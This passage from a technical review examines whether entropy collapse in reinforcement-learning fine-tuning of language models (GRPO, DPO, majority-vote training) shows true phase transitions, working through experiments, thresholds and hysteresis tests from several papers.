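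Independent work confirms that the division can change the final state. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates how probable the best answer should become under a diversity bonus. In one case, the division lowered the calculated probability from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained nine-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695.

Other researchers recommend keeping extra terms out of the division. *ExTra* (2026), which rewards novelty among correct responses, adds its bonus afterward because novelty would otherwise change the standard deviation and could weaken the reward for correctness. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) objects to putting a KL penalty into the reward before the division, which makes the objective a nonlinear function of the success rate, because the penalty would then alter the objective in unintended ways. Both arguments depend on having a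 verifier, whose reward is worth protecting. When the reward comes from a majority vote, the reward itself causes the collapse, so there is good reason to add the exploration term before the division, where the two are scaled together.

### Tests of hysteresis and the optimizer

Hwang and Hwang first tested their predictions on a small network that chooses among 256 ordered actions, as some robot controllers do. In this network, exploration spreads probability to neighboring actions, and the predicted boundaries are 0.143 and 0.283. They trained the network at a series of coefficients, starting from either a spread-out policy or a collapsed one. The prevention threshold is the lowest coefficient that keeps the spread-out policy from collapsing, and the release threshold is the lowest that restores the collapsed policy.

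With exploration in the training objective, plain gradient steps gave a prevention threshold of 0.16 and a release threshold of 0.28. AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, gave 0.20 and 0.28. Its higher prevention threshold seems to come from sampling noise, which makes up most of the gradient near the spread-out state. Unlike plain gradient steps, AdamW does not take smaller steps when gradients are small, so some runs left that state while it was still stable. In a related test, using 256 samples per input instead of 64 lowered AdamW's threshold from about 0.185 to 0.172, closer to the prediction, as expected if finite sampling blurs a sharp boundary.

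Adam can also remove the hysteresis entirely, but only under narrower conditions. In a separate simulation with 64 actions, Hwang and Hwang smoothed the probabilities directly after each optimizer step. Plain gradient steps without sampling noise gave thresholds of 0.0240 and 0.0383, while Adam gave nearly identical thresholds of 0.01378 and 0.01381. Adam rescales the reward's gradient but not the smoothing step that follows, so their relative strength changes as the policy changes. The Adam runs also used sampled rewards and the GRPO division, so the optimizer was not the only difference. The result doesn't show that Adam removes hysteresis in general, since AdamW preserved it when exploration was part of the objective.

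Sampling temperature had no such effect on the stable states. If the trainer samples and computes probabilities at the same temperature, raising it only rescales time in the equations. In 62 of 64 simulated runs, the policy collapsed onto the same answer whatever the temperature. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cut the time to reach 99.9% certainty from 950 steps to 100, with certainty measured at temperature 1 in both cases. In the power map, by contrast, temperature sets the strength of the feedback because each new model learns to reproduce sharpened samples.

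The most direct test of hysteresis in a language model used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 questions with ten options each, under the agreement reward. With groups of 16, the predicted boundaries shift slightly, to 0.0875 and 0.243. Hwang and Hwang started with a collapsed model and gradually raised the coefficient over 900 steps, then started with a spread-out model and lowered it. Across four runs in each direction, the collapsed model recovered at 0.240 to 0.243, while the spread-out model collapsed at 0.103 to 0.119.

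The loop is wide, and its upper end matches a prediction made without fitted parameters. Some of the width may still reflect how fast the coefficient changed. Collapsed models recovered at coefficients of 0.14 to 0.18 when the coefficient was held fixed for 300 steps at a higher learning rate. But at the lower learning rate used for the ramps, all three collapsed models held at 0.18 stayed collapsed, so hysteresis also occurred at a fixed coefficient. The questions also shared parameters and usually collapsed onto the same letter, as in Ding's theory, so each run is closer to one observation than to 64 independent ones.

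The predictions were more reliable outside the window than inside it. None of 132 further runs with new random seeds ended on the wrong side of a boundary, whereas inside the window the result varied with the seed, the learning rate and the optimizer.

### The MATH-500 experiment

The last test used ordinary written solutions. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, introduced a method that trains a model on the same problems it has to solve, with a majority vote as the reward. Hwang and Hwang applied a version of it to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 128 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, chosen so that about half of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. Training lasted 200 steps with eight responses per problem, and a problem counted as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the responses that contained an answer.

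| | Problems collapsed (%) | Pass@1 (%) | Majority answer correct (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 35.4 | 53.7 | 81.6 |
| No bonus | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 56.1 |
| Bonus of 0.6 before division | 0.6 | 36.5 | 51.8 | 71.0 |
| Bonus of 0.6 after division | 71.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 57.2 |

The same bonus with the same coefficient prevented collapse in all six runs when it entered before the division, and in none of the five when it entered afterward. In runs at other coefficients, the first threshold fell between 0.45 and 0.6 (predicted 0.51) and the second between 1.2 and 1.8 (predicted 1.38 for open-ended answers). The theory was less accurate about the state that followed, in which the leading answer kept 56% to 67% of the responses rather than the predicted 71% to 88%.

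Preventing collapse with the bonus raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0% but lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%. Training without the bonus improved pass@1 mainly by making the model give its majority answer almost every time. Pass@1 rose nearly to the accuracy of the majority answer, while that accuracy hardly changed. The bonus kept alternatives available, which helps only if there is a way to pick out the correct one. When a separate reward model chose among 32 responses, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus, 52.6% without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model. On these problems, the bonus limited how much majority-vote training narrowed the range of answers.

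This experiment tests where the thresholds lie but not hysteresis, because none of the runs began from a collapsed model. Two hundred steps are also too few to distinguish a stable spread-out state from a very slow collapse near the threshold.

### The same question with a verifier

The evidence for true bifurcations, meaning changes in which states exist or are stable, is stronger here than for the power map. Hwang and Hwang derived the boundaries from the policy gradient itself, varied a setting that trainers control, and approached the boundaries from both sides. But the derivation depends on a reward that rises with the policy's agreement with itself. If a verifier fixes the rewards, the final policy varies smoothly with the strength of an entropy bonus, as it does with a KL penalty, so a single problem has no window.

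Training with a verifier can nevertheless be very sensitive to exploration. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B exploded by step 40 with a bonus coefficient of 0.005, but not with 0.001. Cui and colleagues had found 0.005 stable, so there is no universally safe value. The clipping rule can have a similarly abrupt effect. Hao and colleagues saw entropy rise throughout training when the lower limit was 0.9 times a token's old probability, and fall nearly to zero when the limit was 0.8 times or less.

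A single-answer model cannot show whether these contrasts reflect a threshold, because it leaves out the coupling between problems and the many tokens of a long response. A more informative test would be to train one model that starts collapsed and another that starts spread out, using a verifier and the same settings for both, and see whether they end in the same state.

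## The view that training freezes the policy in stages

The steps a model learns for solving one problem can help or hinder it on another, so some researchers look for the transition in the structure of the policy, meaning which steps lead to which. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares RLVR to the freezing of a liquid. On this view, training reduces the many routes a model could take through a problem to a few fixed ones, and policy entropy falls because the model has a choice of next step at fewer points along a route.

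### Routes that merge and compete

Hu and colleagues describe reasoning as a random walk on a network. Two partly written responses count as the same node if the model gives nearly the same probabilities to every possible continuation. The preceding text almost determines most tokens, so the walk branches mainly at a minority of high-entropy tokens.

They argue that different responses must share nodes, because a model with d parameters can encode at most about e^d distinguishable distributions, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about e^94,000 texts of 8,192 tokens, the maximum length in their language-model experiments, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters has a limit of about e^1,500,000,000 distributions. The limit therefore doesn't force nodes to be shared at these lengths, so any merging must be caused by training.

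To watch this happen, Hu and colleagues simulated a "concept network" that contains no language model. It has 800 nodes with 40 links leading out of each, and 128 problems, each consisting of a start node and an answer node. A walk earns a reward of 1 if it reaches its answer within 20 steps. A version of GRPO then adjusts the link probabilities, which all the problems share. When the routes of two problems meet at a node, there are two possibilities:

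- If both problems need the same exit, training raises its probability toward 1 and the routes merge.
- If they need different exits, they compete until one exit dominates, and the other problem loses a route it had already learned. Hu and colleagues call this frustration, the physicists' term for constraints that no arrangement can satisfy together.

The competition depends on the whole route. Suppose two problems each reach a shared node with probability 0.5. The first needs exit A, which has probability 0.6, and the second needs exit B, which has probability 0.4. At the node, the average updates initially cancel, because the first problem raises A's logit as much as the second lowers it. But the first problem succeeds more often, so training strengthens its route to the node faster, raising that route's logit by 0.15 times the step size, compared with 0.10 for the second. The first problem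 then reaches the node more often than the second, so A becomes more likely. Any initial lead grows in this way, so the example has feedback but no threshold.

In the simulation, the links with probabilities above 0.95 formed many small, separate trees by about step 20. By step 50 one tree dominated, and by step 800 only one remained. Hu and colleagues call it an inverse tree because many starting points lead into a single outgoing path. Successful walks became shorter while training found a separate shortcut for each problem, then longer as it connected more problems to the existing tree.

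The tree shape is expected, because routes can join but never split if each node keeps only one exit. Hu and colleagues also emphasize that the average number of links per node stays near 2, but this is true of any large tree, since n nodes have n − 1 links and each link touches two nodes. The joining of the separate trees is more informative, but it may depend on a simplification in the model. At a shared node, the walker has no information about which problem it is solving, which makes competition unusually severe. A language model still has the prompt in its context and can learn to choose differently for each problem.

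### The sliding puzzle

Hu and colleagues looked for the same structure in a transformer small enough to examine completely. The task was a puzzle with five tiles on a two-by-three board, in which three kinds of move connect 120 positions. The transformer had one layer and about 14,000 parameters. Given a start and a target position, it wrote a sequence of up to 12 moves. They trained it with GRPO from random weights for 1,000 rounds on 500 pairs of positions, with 1,024 attempts at each pair per round.

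The compression ratio measures how much the policy reuses its states:

R = 1 − (number of distinct states) / (number of decision points)

The count includes only decision points that the policy is reasonably likely to reach. The ratio started near 100%, because an untrained model behaves almost identically everywhere. It fell sharply as the model learned to treat positions differently, then recovered to between 65% and 91%, giving a V-shaped curve. When Hu and colleagues compared probabilities to four decimal places, the final values were about 93% for targets four moves away and 84% for targets six moves away. They used one random seed.

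A nearly deterministic policy would produce much of this compression even if its solutions never passed through the same board position. The measurement covered 700 pairs, including 200 kept for validation. A policy with one fixed four-move answer to each pair would have 2,800 decision points. Only 120 different sequences of one to four moves exist, so the policy would have at most 120 distinct states and a ratio of at least 96%.

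Such a policy would also form inverse trees automatically. Its state is the list of moves still to come, and each move removes the first item. Different lists can become identical after their first moves are removed, but a single list never splits. The tree shape and the recovery of the ratio therefore partly redescribe low entropy, and give little independent evidence of freezing.

### The match with a language model

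Hu and colleagues trained the language model in the comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Like the concept network and the puzzle transformer, it improved quickly and then slowly, and its correct responses first became shorter and then longer. Hu and colleagues consider the lengthening the most distinctive sign of a growing tree. But the average length of a language model's correct responses also rises if the model begins to solve harder problems that need longer solutions.

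Accuracy on some problems rose and then fell, as would be expected if routes compete. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports similar forgetting of training problems. In mathematics, the model kept making new gains, but its losses on previously learned problems grew. These losses limited pass@1, and pass@32 declined. The amount of forgetting varied between settings. These results show that forgetting happens, but Hu and colleagues could trace it to conflicts at particular nodes only in the concept network.

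*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) examines structure more directly, using hidden states estimated from one layer of Llama-8B. The effective number of these states rose during training, peaked about midway and then partly fell back. This resembles the splitting and merging of states in the puzzle, but there the number of states fell roughly tenfold.

### A supervised phase, early and late

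If training freezes good alternatives out of the policy, a brief disturbance at the right moment might restore them. Hu and colleagues tried this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses. They compare this step to annealing, in which reheating a metal lets its atoms settle into a better arrangement.

They intervened at step 100, near the point where improvement slowed and where they expected competition to be greatest. They trained the model with supervision on 3,933 correct responses it had generated to problems it solved less than 10% of the time, then resumed GRPO. The table gives results at step 1,800 for 512 training problems, the Minerva mathematics set, and the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME).

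| Problems and measure | Before training (%) | Standard GRPO (%) | With early supervised phase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, pass@1 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Training problems, pass@128 | 82.2 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Minerva, pass@1 | 23.9 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| Minerva, pass@128 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| AIME, pass@1 | 20.1 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| AIME, pass@64 | 55.9 | 66.2 | 67.7 |

The supervised phase hardly affected pass@1 but raised pass@k at large k by 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. The benefit was clearest on Minerva, where standard training had reduced pass@128 from 69.8% at step 200 to below its starting value. The standard errors for these results are at most 0.5 points, but they come from repeated sampling of the trained models and do not include variation between training runs.

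A later supervised phase, which Hu and colleagues place at step 400, caused a sharp drop in reward, and further reinforcement learning only restored the earlier level. They attribute the drop to the shape of the tree, in which many routes pass through a few bridge nodes, so overwriting one of these cuts off many problems at once. In their account, recovery is quick because the branches survive. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) offers the simpler hypothesis that supervised training may have overwritten what the model had learned, since it changed the parameters in every layer much more than reinforcement learning did.

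Hu and colleagues conclude that timing alone reversed the effect, since the data and the amount of training were the same. But their appendix describes different conditions. The late phase used 798 responses instead of 3,933, and they came from problems that a checkpoint at step 600 had failed to solve. Its learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁵. In the concept network, both interventions raised the probability of unlikely links on a correct route, but the helpful one raised it to 0.1 and the harmful one to 0.5.

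The early and late phases are also hard to compare because the evidence against the late phase is the reward curve, which reflects pass@1, and the early phase barely improved pass@1 either. A fair test would run the supervised phase with the same data and settings at several training steps and measure pass@k each time. Without such a test, the experiment supports using an early supervised phase to preserve variety, but not the claim that it works because of a freezing point.

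### Is there a critical point in the network?

The claim of a critical point comes from an earlier version of the concept network. In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 8,000 nodes on a single problem, with walks of up to 200 steps. Accuracy rose steeply, and the variance of the walk length peaked during the rise. They treat accuracy as the order parameter and compare the variance peak to the peak in liquid helium's specific heat as it becomes a superfluid.

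A peak in variance does not require a critical point. Suppose a fraction p of walks reach the answer in 7 steps and the rest wander for all 200. The variance in length is p(1 − p) × 193², which is 3,352 when p is 0.1 or 0.9 and 9,312 when p is 0.5. It peaks when half the walks succeed, however gradually p rises. At a critical point, the peak would grow and narrow in larger networks, but Cai and colleagues report results for only one network size.

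The other evidence is a power law, which is typical of critical points. Near the peak, the number of walks of length L falls as L to the power −0.16. This distribution is almost flat, dropping only 38% between lengths of 10 and 200. An untrained walker would also produce a nearly flat distribution. It needs thousands of steps on average to find one node among 8,000, so it is about as likely to arrive at step 200 as at step 10.

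Cai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on a single addition problem in base 7. Its accuracy on 128 new problems peaked at about 7%, around the time its training accuracy rose steeply, and then declined. This is useful evidence about when to stop training on very little data. But they plot accuracy against the training step, which they call a "tuning parameter", and a steep change over time is weak evidence of a phase transition.

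The number of problems would be a better control parameter. Hu and colleagues report that the two-stage pattern appears only when the number of problems is much larger than one and much smaller than the number of nodes. With too many problems, conflicting updates prevent coherent structure from forming. There could be a threshold between these regimes, as in Ding's theory, but they do not locate one. For now, freezing is an analogy that has helped researchers devise useful experiments. Hu and colleagues describe the process as "akin to freezing" and suggest that the final state may be closer to a glass.

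### Plateaus in a grid world

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, use a more precise notion of a phase. They consider an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible parameter settings and updates it after n attempts at a task. A phase is a region of similar settings around a local minimum of the regret G, which is the gap between the best possible average return and the policy's own. The learner favors the region with the lowest free energy, approximately

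F = nG + λ ln n

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures complexity. It is low when a large volume of parameter settings gives nearly the same regret. With little data, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. As n grows, the regret term takes over, and a more complex policy with lower regret wins once n exceeds a critical value n*, given by

n*/ln n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in G)

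Suppose the complex policy has a λ that is 98 higher and a regret that is 0.01 lower. The critical number of attempts, n*, is then about 114,000. The learner's belief in the complex policy, relative to the simple one, goes from 5% to 95% within about 640 attempts, or 0.6% of n*. This percentage shrinks as the difference in complexity grows. The number of attempts can serve as a control parameter because the formula describes the learner's settled belief at each n.

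Gradient training does not settle in this way, and Elliott and colleagues leave open exactly how it relates to the Bayesian learner. They tested the weaker prediction that regret should fall in sudden steps while complexity rises. In their experiment, a network moved a mouse toward cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was at a random location in a fraction α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

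With α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, which makes a reward worth 2% less for each step of delay, training typically passed through three policies. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average estimates of λ for these policies were 28, 126 and 329. Each policy lasted for a while, and the changes between them were comparatively quick.

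The order of the policies agrees with the theory, but the experiment did not test the formula for n*. Elliott and colleagues instead fitted the number of updates before the first change, using α and the planning horizon h, which is 1 divided by 1 minus the discount factor:

updates ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1h

This explained 99.3% of the variance. At α = 0.6, it gives about 990 updates for a discount factor of 0.98 and 740 for 0.97. The time varies steadily over the tested range, with no sign of the divergence that critical slowing down would cause. It also increases with α, although Elliott and colleagues argue that a higher α gives the agent more reason to abandon the first policy. The phases are therefore well defined and measured, but the threshold is a property of the idealized learner.

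Policy entropy would not identify these phases reliably. It is 1.39 nats per move for the untrained policy and 0.69 at the first plateau, but the final policy's entropy depends on whether it always takes the same shortest path or varies among several.

### An exact threshold for parity

Rubin and Ringel (2026) derive an actual phase transition in a task simple enough to solve exactly (*RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*). The model reads a sequence of T symbols and must combine them one after another using a fixed multiplication table. It writes one token per step, and only the last token affects the reward. The policy is a table with a separate cell for each combination of step, input symbol and previous token.

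Rubin and Ringel treat each cell of the table as a spin that can point in as many directions as there are tokens. The energy of a deterministic policy is minus its average reward, and the coefficient τ of an entropy bonus acts as the temperature. The resulting system resembles a spin glass, a magnet whose conflicting interactions can trap it in many poor arrangements, but they proved that this kind of table has no such traps when the inputs are independent. From any deterministic policy, a series of single-cell changes leads to a perfect policy without lowering the reward at any step.

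The simplest case is parity, in which the model must determine whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The threshold comes from counting policies:

1. There are 2^(4T − 2) deterministic policies. Exactly 2^(T − 1) are always right, and for long sequences nearly all the others are right half the time.
2. At temperature τ, each policy has a weight of exp(reward/τ), so a perfect policy outweighs a chance-level one by a factor of exp(1/(2τ)).
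3. The chance-level policies outnumber the perfect ones by about 2^(3T − 1). The two groups have equal total weight when exp(1/(2τ)) equals this number, which for long sequences gives τ ≈ 1/(6T ln 2).

As τ rises through this threshold, the average reward falls from 1 to 0.5. The transition is first-order, with the reward as its order parameter, and it narrows as the system grows. The range of τ over which the reward falls from 0.9 to 0.6 is 14% of the threshold for T = 10 and 3.4% for T = 40.

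The calculation describes the equilibrium distribution over policies, which a training run may not reach. For a tabular policy trained with the same entropy bonus, the reward is 0.5 plus half the product of T factors, one for each step. In a ten-step sequence where every factor is 0.1, success exceeds chance by only 5 × 10⁻¹¹. With three or more steps, a policy close enough to random therefore drifts back to random at any positive τ, even below the threshold, where the equilibrium distribution favors perfect policies. This suggests hysteresis, which Rubin and Ringel did not test.

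Training can fail even without traps. With almost no entropy bonus, training on parity succeeded in all 100 runs, but on other tasks with trap-free tables it reached a perfect reward in only 40 of 168. A sampler that could move freely between equally good policies solved every case. Rubin and Ringel attribute the difference to ties, where training spreads probability evenly over equally good actions and then stalls. The stalled policies were not fully deterministic, so a stall does not necessarily indicate entropy collapse.

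Randomly resetting 2% of the table's cells every ten iterations fixed five of the six stalled task types. This is cleaner evidence that a disturbance helps than the supervised phase of Hu and colleagues, because random resets carry no information about correct solutions. Real models are less favorable in one respect, since they reuse the same weights at every step. True traps appeared when Rubin and Ringel made the table share cells between steps or made successive inputs correlated.

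They also trained small transformers from scratch, gradually increasing the sequence length. With entropy coefficients up to 0.1, every run was at chance on sequences of length 8. At 0.3, five of eight runs exceeded 95% accuracy on one five-symbol task, and three of eight did so on another. At 1, runs on the first task still succeeded, but those on the second fell back to about chance. The exact threshold does not predict the change between 0.1 and 0.3, because it applies to parity and the two coefficients weight entropy differently. The successful coefficients were 10 to 100 times the usual values, and Rubin and Ringel expect that such a strong bonus would damage a pretrained model.

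## Is a steep fall during training evidence of a phase transition?

A steep fall in entropy over training steps is weak evidence of a phase transition, because growth at a constant rate can look just as abrupt. How the final state of training changes with a control parameter is better evidence, but few experiments have measured this.

### How steady growth produces an abrupt curve

Suppose a policy initially shows some rewarded behavior in 1 response out of 10,000, and every training step raises the log-odds of that behavior by 0.1. Its probability after t steps is

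p(t) = 1 / (1 + 9,999 exp(−0.1t))

This is logistic growth, and natural-gradient updates with a fixed reward produce exactly this curve. The behavior's probability reaches 1% at about step 46, 50% at step 92 and 99% at step 138. The log-odds rise by 5 every 50 steps, and the equation has no critical point. But someone who evaluated the model every 50 steps would measure 0.01%, 1.5%, 69% and 99.7%, and could easily conclude that something special happened between steps 50 and 100.

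The ordinary policy gradient makes the curve even more abrupt. It raises the log-odds at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), so progress is slowest while the behavior is rare. The behavior's probability stays below 1% for 99% of the time it takes to reach 50%.

Entropy can change just as quickly. If the new behavior replaces a single old one, the entropy of that choice rises from 0.001 nats at the start to 0.69 at step 92, then falls to 0.06 by step 138. The steep fall after step 92 is the second half of an ordinary replacement.

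### Steepness in time and in a control parameter

To look for a phase transition in this example, we need to vary a setting, such as the strength β of a KL penalty toward the starting policy. Suppose the behavior earns a reward of 1 and the alternative earns 0. The best policy then multiplies the behavior's initial odds by exp(1/β), so its final probability is 1% for β = 0.22, 50% for β = 0.11 and 99% for β = 0.07. A phase transition would show up in a plot of final probability against β, but this curve is smooth, although it is steep.

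Even in such a plot, steepness at one size proves little. Going from 10% to 90% takes an increase in 1/β from 7.0 to 11.4, which is 48% of the midpoint value. Now suppose the reward requires ten independent choices, each with an initial probability of 1 in 10,000. The midpoint moves to 1/β = 92, but the rise still takes 4.4, now only 5% of the midpoint. With more and more choices, the change approaches a jump, much as it does in Rubin and Ringel's parity calculation. (No training run would ever sample a behavior with an initial probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, so this jump is a property of the best policy and not something a trainer would see.)

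A smooth fall also doesn't rule out a phase transition, because a system with a real threshold can change smoothly in time. In Ding's simulations with 584 problems, which is close to the critical number, sampling noise determined within about the first 100 passes through the data whether a run collapsed. One could not locate the threshold from any single run's curve.

First-order theory can mostly account for the entropy changes measured in real training. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models with six algorithms. They used the covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and the changes in their logits to predict whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints. The predictions were correct for 95.5% of intervals, excluding failed training.

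Jin and colleagues found only weak correlations when they used advantages in place of the logit changes. They suspect the optimizer is the cause, because the derivation that links advantages to logits assumes plain gradient steps. The two results are compatible because the covariance formula works well once the logit changes are known, but advantages predict those changes poorly. Neither result shows how final entropy depends on a control parameter.

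### The four tests applied to the five accounts

The table applies the tests from the physics of phase transitions to the main work behind each account.

| Account | Control parameter varied? | Change narrows with size? | Hysteresis? | Slower recovery near the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth decline (Cui and colleagues) | Yes, at a few values | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sudden jump (Truong and Truong) | Yes, feedback strength | Not tested in the network | Yes in the equations, unclear in the network | Yes in the equations, not measured in the network |
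| Collective instability (Ding) | Yes, number of problems | Yes, but slowly | Not tested | Does not apply |
| Exploration threshold (Hwang and Hwang) | Yes, exploration coefficient | Not tested | Yes, in a language model | Predicted, not measured |
| Freezing (Hu and colleagues) | No, only training time | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The recovery test doesn't apply to Ding's theory because an undecided policy in that theory keeps drifting toward certainty even without a disturbance, so it has no steady state to return to. The smooth account predicts no threshold, so the gaps in the first row aren't evidence against it, but they don't rule out a threshold either.

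Hysteresis in the exploration experiments is the most convincing evidence, partly because Hwang and Hwang also tested a case where it should vanish. In their network with 256 actions, the theory predicts no hysteresis if the trainer divides the reward's advantages by the group's standard deviation but leaves the exploration term undivided. In that case, spread-out and collapsed starting policies reached nearly the same final state at every coefficient, with average top probabilities within 0.024 of each other in four seeds. When the trainer also divided the exploration term, the final states differed again. Slow training alone would not obviously explain why the difference disappeared only in the predicted case.

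### Preference training in three model families

A denser sweep comes from a different kind of fine-tuning. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, it minimizes

−ln σ(β(d₁ − d₂))

where σ is the logistic function, and d₁ and d₂ are the changes in log-probability, relative to the starting model, of the preferred and rejected responses. Pollanen trained fresh copies of three seven-billion-parameter models for 200 steps each at 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1. Short probes then measured whether each model gave correct answers a higher log-probability than wrong ones.

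The three model families responded differently. Mistral's average score on logic probes was negative at low and high β, but positive at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. LLaMA-2's logic score stayed negative throughout, while its formatting and its resistance to false claims changed. In Qwen1.5, some abilities gradually improved as others declined.

Mistral's sharp change is less clear than it first appears. Its logic score went from −0.23 at β = 0.006 to +0.16 at 0.008 and −0.06 at 0.009. The standard deviation across five seeds at 0.006 was about 0.13, so noise could explain some of the changes of sign. Zero also has no special meaning for this score. At β = 0.010, the score of +0.04 was an average of three probes that scored −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62. The variation between seeds, which peaked near the edge of the band, fits a transition better, as does the 37% drop in the training score's step-to-step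 fluctuation between 0.008 and 0.009.

Pollanen also tested whether the order of training matters. Five Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 had an average logic score of +0.29, while five others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12 (p = 0.032). Since the second group trained for twice as long, the experiment can't separate the effect of order from that of extra training. A third group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have controlled for training length. *Capability Traps in DPO* (2026), which also tested three open models, reports lasting damage after a period of aggressive training, but to mathematics and formatting.

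The meaning of a higher β is also unclear. Pollanen treats it as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, but suggests elsewhere that the pull toward the starting model may dominate above the sensitive band. In the standard derivation of DPO, β is the strength of that pull. Pollanen uses "phase transition" to describe sharp, seed-sensitive and history-dependent changes, and does not claim critical exponents. The experiments are not evidence about entropy collapse in particular, but they are a good reason to repeat any sweep on more than one model family.

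### Entropy that rises again

In agent training, entropy often rises again after it collapses, even under unchanged settings. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained Qwen and Llama models to do household tasks in a text-based simulation and to shop on a simulated website. Entropy repeatedly fell and then rose sharply. If collapse were a one-way transition into a stable low-entropy phase, entropy should have stayed low.

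They explain the cycle in three phases:

1. **Descent.** The model learns the required format for its actions. Probability moves from many kinds of malformed response to a small set of valid ones, and entropy falls.
2. **Eruption.** Correct and incorrect responses now have similar internal representations, so an update that makes an incorrect response less likely also affects correct ones. Valid responses lose probability, and entropy rises.
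3. **Subsidence.** The more varied responses interfere with each other less. Training can reinforce the correct ones again, and entropy falls until the responses are similar enough for the next eruption.

The eruption depends on how updates combine. If g(i) is the gradient of the log-probability of response i, one small update changes that log-probability in proportion to

Σ A(j) g(i)·g(j)

where A(j) is the advantage of response j and the sum runs over the group. Take one correct response with an advantage of +1 and one wrong response with −1. Suppose the correct response's gradient has a squared length of 1, and its dot product with the other gradient is 1.5. The update adds 1 and subtracts 1.5, so the correct response becomes less likely despite its positive advantage. Similarity alone is not enough for this, because the dot product can exceed 1 only if the wrong response has the larger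 gradient.

Measurements support parts of this explanation. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradients of wrong responses overlapped more with the rest of the group just before an eruption than just after it. The log-probabilities of correct and valid responses also fell during training. When Li, Im and Li added a loss that trains the model to represent correct and incorrect responses differently, the eruptions became milder, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model's success on the shopping task rose from 0% to 79.7%. This is good evidence that separating the representations helps, although the added loss could also improve learning in other ways.

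The cycles show that low entropy need not be permanent. They also show that entropy alone does not determine what happens next, because it rose through values at which it had previously fallen. At least one other variable must matter, plausibly the similarity between responses. Some damage remains after each period of high entropy. Repeated sentences and invented product details became more common during these periods, and training reinforced them whenever the response still earned a reward.

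A steep rise or fall during training at fixed settings is not in itself a phase transition. A transition could exist at a setting where training changes from steady to cyclic, such as a particular weight of the added loss, but finding it would require training with a range of weights.

### When GRPO runs out of signal

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, propose a threshold based on how often every response in a GRPO group earns the same reward, which leaves the group without a learning signal. For a group of g independent responses, each correct with probability p, the expected variance of the rewards follows in three steps:

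1. Let r be the fraction of correct responses. Since every reward is 0 or 1, the variance within the group is r(1 − r), or r − r².
2. The average of r is p. The average of r² is p² + p(1 − p)/g, because r varies from group to group with variance p(1 − p)/g.
3. Subtracting gives p − p² − p(1 − p)/g, which equals p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

With groups of eight, the expected variance is 0.133 at p = 0.187 and 0.017 at p = 0.02. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives every mixed group the same total variance, so the share of groups without any signal becomes more important. That share is

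(1 − p)^g + p^g

and equals 19% at p = 0.187, 50% at p = 0.083 and 85% at p = 0.02. Aphale and Liu call 0.083 the threshold for groups of eight.

This threshold is a convenient point on a smooth curve, where the share is 47% at p = 0.09 and 54% at p = 0.075. The formula also applies to one problem at a time, so it can't be used with a p averaged over many problems. A model that always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest has an average p of 0.2, well above the threshold, yet none of its groups carries a signal.

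To test the idea, Aphale and Liu gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs of supervised training on programming problems, followed by 400 steps of GRPO. The table shows averages over three seeds. They measured entropy only at the first token of the response, so their measure is not policy entropy in the usual sense.

| Supervised epochs | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO |
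|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

Longer supervised training raised pass@1 before reinforcement learning but lowered the later peak in pass@10 from 0.806 to 0.481. The checkpoint with the best initial accuracy was therefore the worst starting point by this measure. The decline was nearly linear, at 0.06 to 0.08 per epoch throughout, so this sweep shows no threshold if the number of supervised epochs is the control parameter.

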